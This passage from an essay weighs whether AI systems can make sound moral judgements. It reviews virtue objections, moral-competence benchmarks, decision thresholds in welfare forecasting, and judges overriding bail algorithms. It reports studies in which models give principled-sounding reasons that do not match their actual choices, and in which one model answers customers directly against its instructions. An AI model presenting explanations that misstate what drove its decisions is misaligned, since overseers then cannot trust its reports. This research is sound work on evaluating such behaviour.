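Functionalists reply that someone acts for a reason if the reason makes the right sort of difference to what she does. A counsellor who pays because the family is hungry would reconsider if she learned their cupboards were full. If the office ran out of stamps, she would look for food elsewhere. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a program by changing the file, or by altering the program's internal states to see which ones affect the decision. One such connection is not enough, since even the program that pays anyone with an income up to $155 responds to the family's income. But as a system shows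 more of the pattern, it becomes harder to say what it lacks that the counsellor has.

Purves and colleagues could answer that the program has no conscious experience, so the family's hunger doesn't matter to it. They may be right, and that would affect how much credit the program deserved, but it would give the family no reason to expect a different decision.

Unlike this second objection, *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, by Groff and Symons, predicts that a trained system would reach wrong verdicts. They grant for the sake of argument that such a system could match a nice teenager, who means well and usually does the right thing in familiar situations, but they doubt that it could tell which of two conflicting values should come first. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then get the chance to travel to see Primus, a rock band you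 have wanted to hear all your life. Groff and Symons think that some adults would forgive you for going, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise. A machine would need further training to rank the two values, and they ask whether that training would then need ranking against something else.

They trace the problem to metaphysics. They defend an Aristotelian view on which things act by exercising powers, and scientific laws only describe the results. Habits produce regular behaviour, which a program can imitate. Practical wisdom is, by definition, a power that no set of regular patterns describes. The one exception, that a wise person reliably finds the right course of action, is unhelpful.

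One reply is that a learning program doesn't need to be taught separately how to rank values, because it can learn this from verdicts on whole cases in which they conflict. MedEthEx learned when preventing harm should outweigh a patient's autonomy, though only from cases that ethicists had scored. Groff and Symons also say that artefacts have powers, so they need to explain why no artefact could have the power of practical wisdom. If the explanation is that no program can have it by definition, we can ask how we know that any human being has it.

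GPT-4o's refusal to spend an extra cent on flour is what Groff and Symons would expect from a teenager. Fine-tuning then made the model more flexible, even in new scenarios. Groff and Symons could say that it had only acquired a better habit, but if better habits keep producing better verdicts, their prediction becomes hard to test. They also acknowledge that little of their argument will be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians, who don't need the distinction between a nice teenager and a wise adult.

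### Virtue and correct output

In March 2026, the Angelicum, a pontifical university in Rome, held a conference on whether AI can be a tool for virtue. Many attendees were Thomists, who follow the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and, through him, Aristotle. Mares reports in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* that the Dominican priest Alejandro Crosthwaite told them that "virtue is not correct output" but "right reason embodied in a self-determining agent". He argued that a language model predicts text from statistical patterns, so it doesn't deliberate, has no will and does not see the good as something to aim at.

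Another priest, Jean Gové, who coordinates an AI research group at the Vatican, read aloud from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", declines to define those terms, and hopes that Claude's understanding of ethics might one day surpass our own. The audience laughed. Gové said that Anthropic does more about ethics than comparable companies, but he objected that the constitution does not define the good, rank goods or identify a final end for good actions to serve. He hoped the constitution would make Claude a safer tool.

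Crosthwaite's argument would apply even to a machine that never gave a wrong verdict, so Crosthwaite denies only that the machine has virtue. To a functionalist, "it predicts text" describes a system at one level, much as "her neurons fire" describes a counsellor. We can't tell from either description whether deliberation is going on. Crosthwaite would say that a person also determines her own ends, but that reply raises the same question about upbringing as Sison and Redín's argument.

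Gové's objection may be less damaging than it sounds, because children learn to be kind long before they can define goodness, as Aristotle would expect. But they learn from adults who show them what a good life looks like, and on Gové's reading, the constitution doesn't specify what a good life is.

### Performance and competence

Language models can give impressive moral advice in ordinary conversations. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that chatbots appear to give reasonable answers to moral quandaries. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that the best models almost always answer a moral problem more sensibly than most people.

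In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* that right answers are not enough. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the paper with help from one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is close to acting for the right reasons, which Purves and colleagues think no robot can do. May thinks that current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it, and that researchers should therefore develop tests for it.

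One difficulty is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. As Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath. Most existing tests could not detect this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, but only 33 asked for justifications and 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent. Sixty-six used test cases that were fixed in advance, so newer models may have been trained on them.

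Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests that use unfamiliar cases to mislead a system that only matches patterns. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will be the son's genetic half-sibling, so the case resembles incest, but its ethical implications are different. A model that condemned the donation as incest would probably be relying on the resemblance, while one that accepted it would have done better but might simply be permissive. To check this, researchers could change the story so that the egg came from the donor's own daughter, and see whether the model now mentioned the risks of inbreeding. The original example is less useful now that journalists have written about it, since later models may learn the answer from their articles.

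Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary many details of each case, some relevant and others not. Lying to your husband is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning his surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Irrelevant details often change models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements did not hold. Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

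Morality varies between cultures, and even a clever test cannot remove this last difficulty. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers around the world may need to develop tests for their own cultures.

If a model passed all these tests, a functionalist would have strong grounds for calling it morally competent. The results would not persuade Sparrow or Crosthwaite, because neither thinks a machine's shortcoming is insensitivity to the facts of a case.

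### Stated reasons and chosen actions

Another way to detect imitation is to compare a model's written reasoning with its choices. Tests such as *MoReBench* score the quality of the reasoning, but a model may produce a good argument that had no influence on its answer. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, cite earlier experiments in which models' explanations misrepresented what had led to their answers.

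In a study published in March 2026, Kasat and colleagues gave 13 language models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and that of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. They prompted the models in three ways and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at stages 1 and 2 reason about punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and to rules, and at stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles.

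| Stages | Share of model responses | Approximate share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | 13% | 65% |
| 5–6 | 86% | 20% |

Model size made little difference. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17, and the highest average was 6.00. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher had no statistically significant effect.

Kasat and colleagues found that the models' reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave reasons from stage 5 or 6 for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. They call this "moral decoupling". They suspect that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning like them, which they call "moral ventriloquism", but they accept that behaviour alone can't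 prove it.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it looks, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. Someone at any stage may think that Heinz should or shouldn't steal the drug. A counsellor who refuses the family on $151 may be obeying orders, which is stage 4, or protecting a fair system for every applicant, which could be stage 5. A high-stage argument therefore doesn't necessarily contradict a choice that looks low-stage. A more informative test would check whether each argument supports the choice that follows it, and whether the choice changes when the argument's main premise is false.

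Kasat and colleagues also found that each model reasoned at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and inferred that the models weren't responding to the particular problem. But two answers that both appeal to rights may depend on entirely different facts. It is also unclear why a machine should have to pass through the same stages as a child. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to say, and that the models acting as judges had similar training. Their results do show that high-minded moral language is easy to produce. If a model with 8 billion parameters can fill its answers with appeals to dignity and universal rights, the ability to explain a verdict in one's own words is poor evidence of Hills's kind of understanding without the other abilities.

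### Coherence before content

Libert and colleagues proposed a more basic test in September 2026. They point out that people disagree about which moral principles a system should follow, but a system can't follow any principles if its verdicts change for no reason. They therefore leave open which verdict is right in a dilemma and measure four things, each of which would apply to a program deciding whether to pay families slightly over the limit:

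- Stability (S): its decisions don't change if someone rewords the file.
- Monotonicity (M): as incomes rise from $151 to $400, it may become less willing to pay, but it doesn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness (D): if it sees the same file many times, it nearly always gives the same answer.
- Pareto viability (P): if everyone involved prefers one option and the people in charge have authorised it, it picks that option.

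Decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of the case, where p is the share of runs in which the system takes a given action. A system that always or never takes the action scores 1, and one that takes it half the time scores 0. For Pareto viability, a system scores 1 if it always picks the option that everyone prefers and 0 if it does so half the time. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, (S × M × D × P)^¼, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

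Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three scenarios. In one, an engineer asks a monitoring system to stop a chemical leak, but the system's instructions are to wait for approval. In another, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about data policies, a question the assistant is supposed to answer with a link. In the third, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. The researchers wrote five wordings and five levels of severity for each scenario, as well as versions in which everyone agreed on what to do. Each model made 3,500 decisions per scenario.

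| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest shift from rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
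| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

The last column shows that, with severity held constant, a change of wording could move Claude Sonnet 4.6 from taking an action almost every time to almost never taking it. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. This bears on knowledge as well as understanding. If a model pays the family only because the file says "household" and not "family", it is right by luck, so it doesn't know that it should pay.

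The models failed in different ways. On the data policy, six of the nine had decisiveness below 0.20, which means their choices were close to random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive there and always gave the customer a direct answer, sometimes even when the legal team had said that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. Its Pareto viability was only 0.43, so it picked the better option a little over 70% of the time.

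These are worst cases from three scenarios, and Libert and colleagues say they want to demonstrate a method, not rank models. They leave open whether each model has a stable policy that the wording obscures or has no underlying policy. Further training might help in the first case, but in the second, people would have to rely on external restrictions on the model.

### Whether people would pass

A very simple program could score 1 on all four measures without understanding anything about hunger. Suppose it refuses every family above $150 unless a supervisor has authorised the payment and everyone agrees to it. It reads only the income and the authorisation, so rewording the file has no effect. Its verdict stays the same as incomes rise, so it never goes back and forth, and it always follows an agreed instruction. In the chemical leak case, several smaller models similarly scored highly by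 siding with the engineer however much harm the leak would do. Libert and colleagues intend their test as a minimum requirement, and they warn that training models to pass it could make them rigid.

Adversarial tests are harder to pass, but they can't prove competence either, since the next unfamiliar case may expose a pattern that the others missed. According to MINT Lab's *lab overview*, it is easier to show that models are incompetent than to prove they are competent. Passing a series of these tests would still be good evidence of competence.

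Neither Libert and colleagues nor Kasat and colleagues gave their tests to people. In *Moral evaluations*, Stanford's course notes on the *Nature* paper, a student asks whether moral competence is inherently a human trait. There are reasons to doubt that all humans have it. In interviews by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, many people kept condemning a story about harmless, consensual incest after they had run out of reasons, so they might also fail the case of the donated sperm. Details that were not meant to alter the facts swayed the people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, and the philosophers whom Kilov and colleagues tested did not do significantly better than lay people.

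As a group, the people who judged the $151 family would score only 0.34 on decisiveness, because about 79% of them would pay. They would also score lower on monotonicity because they were inconsistent about the families on $201 and $226. But each person may be perfectly consistent. Testing one person is difficult because she will remember the file if she sees it twice in a day. A benefits office could avoid this by giving each counsellor reworded versions of the same file several weeks apart, and giving the program the same versions.

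## Value judgements inside a forecast

A benefits office that doubts whether any program can judge well might still want one that forecasts. The program would estimate that the family on $151 has a 0.30 probability of severe hardship if the office refuses, and the counsellor would make the moral judgement. The office could then ignore the arguments about virtue and remorse, since forecasting requires neither, but only if the forecast contains no moral judgement of its own.

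### Predictions and payoffs

Economists have defended this division of labour most clearly. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. A policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dances cause rain. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. He only needs to know how likely rain is, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues think many public decisions resemble the umbrella decision, and that machine learning suits these decisions because its techniques are designed to predict accurately.

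They write the payoff as π(X, Y), where X is the action and Y the outcome. If the policymaker changes the action slightly, the payoff changes by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which for an umbrella depends on how much it rains. The second is how much the outcome matters, multiplied by how much the action changes it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the rain, so the second term is zero and the person deciding whether to carry one needs only a forecast. This assumes they already know the payoff π, which includes how much they mind getting wet.

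Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement for people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They used insurance claims to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They estimated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million to people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit, nearly four in five of those who lost their place.

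The mortality figures can't settle whether this exchange is acceptable. If all survivors benefit equally, moving operations to healthier patients increases the total benefit. But a patient in severe pain could reasonably object to being made to wait because people with similar records tend to die soon. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, add that patients value surgery differently and accept different risks, and that the model gives them no way to express these preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues found that some signs of need, such as visits to doctors about joint pain, didn't vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests that the riskiest patients needed the surgery about as much as the others.

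In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use "judgement" for the process of working out the payoffs. A bank refuses a card transaction it knows is fraudulent and approves one it knows is legitimate. When it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer and how bad to let a fraud through. In a later article, *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), the same economists say that prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes and judgement assigns values to their consequences.

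This is only part of what a good counsellor does, since she also notices the newborn whom the form left out. Agrawal and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that working out payoffs is not itself a prediction problem. Goldfarb has since accepted, in an interview with the podcast Justified Posteriors (*Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*), that a machine with enough data could in principle learn to predict people's judgement. He thinks there may never be enough data, and that people's judgement changes over time. Still, his concession means that the economists have separated two questions without showing that only people can answer the second. He also warns that a company choosing an AI vendor hands the vendor much of the work of knowing what matters. An office that buys a forecast may therefore be buying some of the vendor's values too.

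### The decision threshold

Suppose the office can make two mistakes. It can refuse a family that then suffers severe hardship, which costs R, or it can pay a family that would have managed without help, which costs N. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a payment always prevents the hardship and that correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability of hardship after a refusal, refusing has an expected cost of p × R, and paying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. Paying is better when

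p × R > (1 − p) × N

which we can rearrange as

p > N / (N + R)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In general, one should act when the probability exceeds the harm of acting wrongly divided by the sum of the harms of acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act. The table applies this rule to the family on $151.

| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Cost of a needless payment | Threshold | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Decision |
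|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 27 | 7 | Pay |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 15 | 35 | Refuse |

The forecast is 0.30 in both rows. The decision depends only on how bad a wrongful refusal is relative to a needless payment, and the office should pay this family if it thinks the refusal is more than two and a third times as bad. Two counsellors who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether to pay the family without either being wrong about the facts.

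We can also infer an office's values from its decisions. If it pays only when the probability exceeds 0.50, it is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even if nobody there believes they are. Labels can hide such choices. If the program prints "low risk" instead of 0.30, someone has set the threshold for "low", but the counsellor may take the label for a fact. Accuracy figures can also mislead her, because they normally weight all errors equally. If one refused family in ten suffers severe hardship, a program that always predicts "no hardship" is 90% accurate but useless, because it identifies none of those families.

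Using one threshold for everybody can treat groups unequally, even though it may seem neutral. Suppose a child-welfare agency receives reports about 100 families in each of two districts. A program gives every family either a 0.6 or a 0.2 probability of having maltreated a child, and these probabilities are correct in both districts. The agency investigates every family with a probability of 0.6, which means 50 families in the first district and 10 in the second.

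The agency investigates 20 of the 60 innocent families in the first district (33%) and 4 of the 76 in the second (about 5%). It could reduce this gap by using a different threshold in each district, but then it would treat families with the same probability differently. Wang and colleagues cite theorems showing that such conflicts are unavoidable when the underlying rates differ. Even with a more careful forecast, the agency would still have to decide which kind of equality to give up.

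All of this is consistent with the economists' view. A program that only reports probabilities leaves these moral decisions to whoever sets the thresholds. But someone also has to decide what the program should predict.

### What the number is a probability of

The office has no record of which families suffered severe hardship. To train a program, it needs a recorded event, such as an eviction, a hospital visit or a second application for food stamps.

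The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that helped child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate for maltreatment, had the same problem. Maltreatment often goes unrecorded, so according to Wang and colleagues, the developers predicted two other events. The program predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if they did.

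In 2017 the developers gave the program's accuracy as 73% for new reports and 77% for foster care, and compared it to a mammogram's. They later found that these figures were too high because of data leakage, meaning that the program had been tested using information it would not have in real use. A more basic difficulty is that both outcomes are human decisions. A neighbour or teacher decides whether to make a report, and officials decide whether to put a child in foster care. Even a program that always predicted foster care correctly would be predicting what officials do, including their mistakes.

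Suppose officials wrongly take one child from her parents and overlook another who is being beaten. The data would count the first child as at risk and the second as safe. Predicting hospital injuries instead would avoid this mistake but miss neglect. Developers cannot choose between predicting removals and predicting injuries by asking which a program predicts more accurately, because the event that is easier to predict may matter less. Social scientists call a measure valid if it captures what it is supposed to, and *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies this idea to predictive programs.

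The inputs also had gaps. The Allegheny data came from public services, so it recorded a family's visits to a public clinic but not private therapy the family paid for. Wang and colleagues argue that the program may therefore have predicted poverty instead of maltreatment. They add that the score could not distinguish a child at risk because of poverty, whom money might be enough to help, from one at risk because of abuse. They also cite Virginia Eubanks, who argues that high scores led to closer scrutiny of families, which made officials more likely to remove a child, so a forecast of this kind can be partly self-fulfilling.

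Defenders of the division can reply that "this child has a 20% chance of entering foster care within two years" is a purely factual claim, which anyone can check by following many children with that score. On this view, the values lie in choosing the question and in treating the answer as a measure of danger. I think this is right about the sentence, and an agency that described its scores this way would mislead fewer people. But the reply undermines the idea that a person can supply all the values afterwards, because no choice of threshold will turn a forecast of foster care into a forecast of maltreatment.

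### Harms that nobody counted

Even a well-chosen target covers only some of what a decision affects. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues say that anyone using such predictions must specify "the scope of payoff functions", meaning which consequences count. For example, a typical bail score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date if a judge releases him. It does not estimate what jail would do to him, such as the loss of his job. A judge who has a number for the risks of release but none for the harms of jail may easily give the risks too much weight.

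The choice of target also affects which remedies people think of. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear. Other defendants may miss court because they can't take time off work. Someone who sees only a high probability that a defendant will not appear might conclude that the judge should jail him, even if a text message reminder would have been enough to get him to court.

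A forecast of risk doesn't show who would benefit most from help either. Suppose another family has a 0.60 probability of severe hardship because their landlord is about to evict them, and food stamps would reduce it only to 0.55. For the family on $151, food stamps would reduce it from 0.30 to 0.05. If the office ranks families by risk, it pays the family facing eviction first, although the same payment would reduce the probability of hardship five times as much for the family on $151. The office pays families in order to change the outcome, so its decision differs from the one about the umbrella.

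Wang and colleagues say they have found no real decision for which a forecast was enough to identify the best intervention. Unlike the objection about targets, this one could be met with more forecasting. The office could estimate what would happen to each family with and without the payment, but that is difficult to do from old records. One hospital program predicted fewer readmissions for patients with asthma because doctors had often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If the counsellors used to phone a food bank for the hungriest families they refused, those families would likewise look safe to refuse.

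Wang and colleagues make seven objections to systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight such systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that we should presume these systems illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. Several of the objections, such as poor accuracy on new populations, are factual, and much of the evidence is indirect because the companies publish little. The pattern is still a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, especially when a public agency makes a serious decision that people can't avoid.

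Their criticism doesn't apply to hand-written welfare rules like the $150 limit. Income is also only a substitute for need, and someone had to choose it, but people can understand a limit, plan around it and argue about it. Wang and colleagues also think such categories can reflect reasons that aren't predictions. When Covid vaccines were scarce, US health workers were among the first to receive them, partly because they were at high risk and partly as a reward for their courage. A ranking based only on the predicted risk of death would have ignored the second reason. However, a health department could consider predicted risk and still give health workers priority. Relying on the score alone is what excludes any consideration of what people deserve, and Wang and colleagues accept that their criticisms are weaker when a score is only one factor among several.

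### Asking about facts and asking about rules

So far, facts and values have been separate questions. An office could ask people whether each family is in severe hardship, train a program on their answers and then apply its rule to the program's output. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether the rule applies.

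The researchers invented four codes, for dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. The dog code, for example, banned dogs that were large, aggressive or not well groomed. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or short texts for each code and recruited paid online workers to label them.

For each item, 20 people answered a factual question about each of the three features without seeing the rule. If someone said any feature was present, the researchers recorded a violation. Another 20 people read the rule and said whether the item violated it, then selected the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

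In all four settings, people's answers were significantly more likely to imply a violation when the questions were factual. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Ignoring the direction of each difference, the average gap per item ranged from about 10 to 20 points. Zewe, reporting the study for MIT News, gives the range as 8 to 20. The directional figures are more informative because, on an item that splits opinion evenly, two groups of 20 would typically differ by 12 or 13 points by chance, even if they answered the same question.

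Balagopalan and colleagues then tested whether people who saw the rule answered differently because they knew more about the setting, since an outfit may seem revealing in an office but not at a party. They told a third group what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office or school. This group's factual answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts. In smaller checks, it made no significant difference whether people assessed the features before or after giving a verdict, or whether the researchers asked about complying with the rule instead of violating it.

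Next, they trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the verdicts, and tested both against verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often reported violations that people hadn't found. The average loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels. For the forum comments, training on verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. A landlord who wanted a fair program for enforcing his dog rule should pay for verdict labels before a larger model.

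The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* draws a stronger conclusion, that reasoning about norms is "qualitatively different" from reasoning about facts. But Balagopalan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that people may think it worse to accuse someone wrongly than to describe a photograph wrongly. This would change only how sure they need to be before answering "yes". Suppose someone thinks a dog is 60% likely to be aggressive. If she considers both errors equally bad, her threshold is 50% and she answers "yes". If she thinks wrongly banning a dog is twice as bad as wrongly allowing it, her threshold rises to 67% and she answers "no". Her estimate is the same in both cases, and a program could copy both answers with two thresholds.

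Part of the gap may also have come from counting any one of three features as a violation. If people mistakenly said "yes" to each factual question 5% of the time, and these mistakes were independent, the count would wrongly show a violation for about 14% of people. Such mistakes don't easily explain why people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they had seen the rule. But those people were choosing reasons for a verdict they had just given, so someone who had decided that a dog was acceptable had little reason to tick "aggressive".

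Researchers could test the threshold explanation by asking both groups how likely each feature is to be present. If the probabilities matched and only the yes-or-no answers differed, a change of threshold would explain the result. If people who had read the rule thought the dog less likely to be aggressive, their values would be affecting their view of the facts, and the economists' division would be much harder to maintain. Researchers could also test the explanation by telling some people that a violation leads to a warning and others that it leads to eviction.

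*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* attributes the difference to who is judging rather than to the question, because people's judgements express their values and have consequences for their own lives, whereas a language model's judgement is "merely a linguistic prediction". Balagopalan and colleagues' results give this view little support. Their participants had nothing personal at stake in photographs of other people's dogs, yet answered the two questions differently. The models trained on verdicts also predicted those verdicts better than the other models did, so models could learn at least some of the difference from examples.

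The study's participants also decided only whether an item broke a rule, while the counsellor has to decide whether to enforce it. People who agree that $151 is above the limit can still disagree about whether to pay. The effect might even reverse if the office added an exception for severe hardship, because saying "yes" to a violation harms the dog's owner, while saying "yes" to hardship helps the family. People who like to give others the benefit of the doubt might therefore find hardship more often when they know that their answer decides the payment, and a program trained on purely factual labels would then refuse too many families.

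## People deciding with a forecast in hand

Suppose the benefits office accepts that its forecast reflects some value judgements, but still prints it on every file and leaves the decision to the counsellor. For the family on $151, the forecast is still 0.30. For this arrangement to work, the counsellor has to notice when the forecast is wrong, and also when it is right but something else matters more. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how well people notice wrong forecasts, but very little about how well they notice when something else should outweigh a correct one.

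### The broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that people should override a formula in a case like this, but he thought few real cases were like it. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it almost certainly keeps a man at home. A clinician who departs from a formula usually has much weaker evidence, such as a feeling that this patient is unusually determined. People who look for exceptions also tend to find too many.

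For example, suppose a formula gives each of 100 men an 80% chance of going to the cinema, and 80 of them go. If it predicts that all of them will go, it is right 80 times. An observer who overrides it only for two men with broken legs, who stay home, is right 82 times. But if she also overrides it for ten men who looked tired, and eight of those go anyway, she is right only 76 times. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the reason for doing so picks out cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time. Tiredness may well lower a man's chance of going out but leave it far above half.

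Some psychologists rejected the use of group statistics to predict what an individual would do. In the 1940s, Gordon Allport called it a fatal non sequitur to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. Allport was right that an individual may differ from the group in ways that matter, but a counsellor can use those differences only if she knows what they are. Meehl later asked his critics to imagine playing Russian roulette once, choosing between a revolver with one bullet and one with five. Nobody would call the odds irrelevant because the event was unique.

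Later research mostly supported Meehl about accuracy, though formulas were only modestly better. Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies comparing mental health practitioners with statistical methods. In the most rigorous group of results, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. These studies compared clinicians with formulas, but the counsellor has both her own judgement and a forecast. She could in principle do better than either alone by following the forecast except when she knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg.

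### Correcting a forecast and declining to act on it

The counsellor might learn that someone stole the family's savings yesterday. This is a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the forecast did not take into account. The true probability of hardship is then well above 0.30, and she should replace that number.

Alternatively, the counsellor might accept the 0.30 forecast and still reject the program's recommendation. Suppose the program recommends refusal because the office issues stamps only when the forecast is above 0.50, but a colleague has already promised the family that they will get them. The promise doesn't make the family any more likely to go hungry, but it gives the counsellor a reason to issue the stamps that a more accurate forecast would not remove.

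The difference matters because researchers usually judge overrides by what happens afterwards. If the office assumes that the only good reason to pay is to prevent hardship, a payment made to keep a promise will often look like a forecasting error. Someone studying the records might conclude that the counsellor forecasts badly, although she never disagreed with the forecast.

### Judges and bail

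Bail decisions are the best-studied case. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the people whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compare the results.

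In a citywide simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailing by about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were required to consider under New York law.

The result shows that the judges' decisions were much worse than the algorithm's at preventing missed court dates, but not that they were worse overall. A judge may have released a risky defendant because the defendant was the only person looking after his children. Since judges may have had other aims, Kleinberg and colleagues checked that the gains remained when they counted other kinds of crime and when they required the algorithm not to increase racial disparities. They could not check for an aim such as keeping a family together, because their data contained too little about defendants' lives.

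The judges in that study had not seen the algorithm's predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) studies judges who had seen them. It is probably the most informative recent field study of people overriding algorithmic recommendations. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain.

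The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Some of these overrides could mean that a judge was more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. To estimate how the defendants she detained would have behaved, they used the results of other judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

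On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

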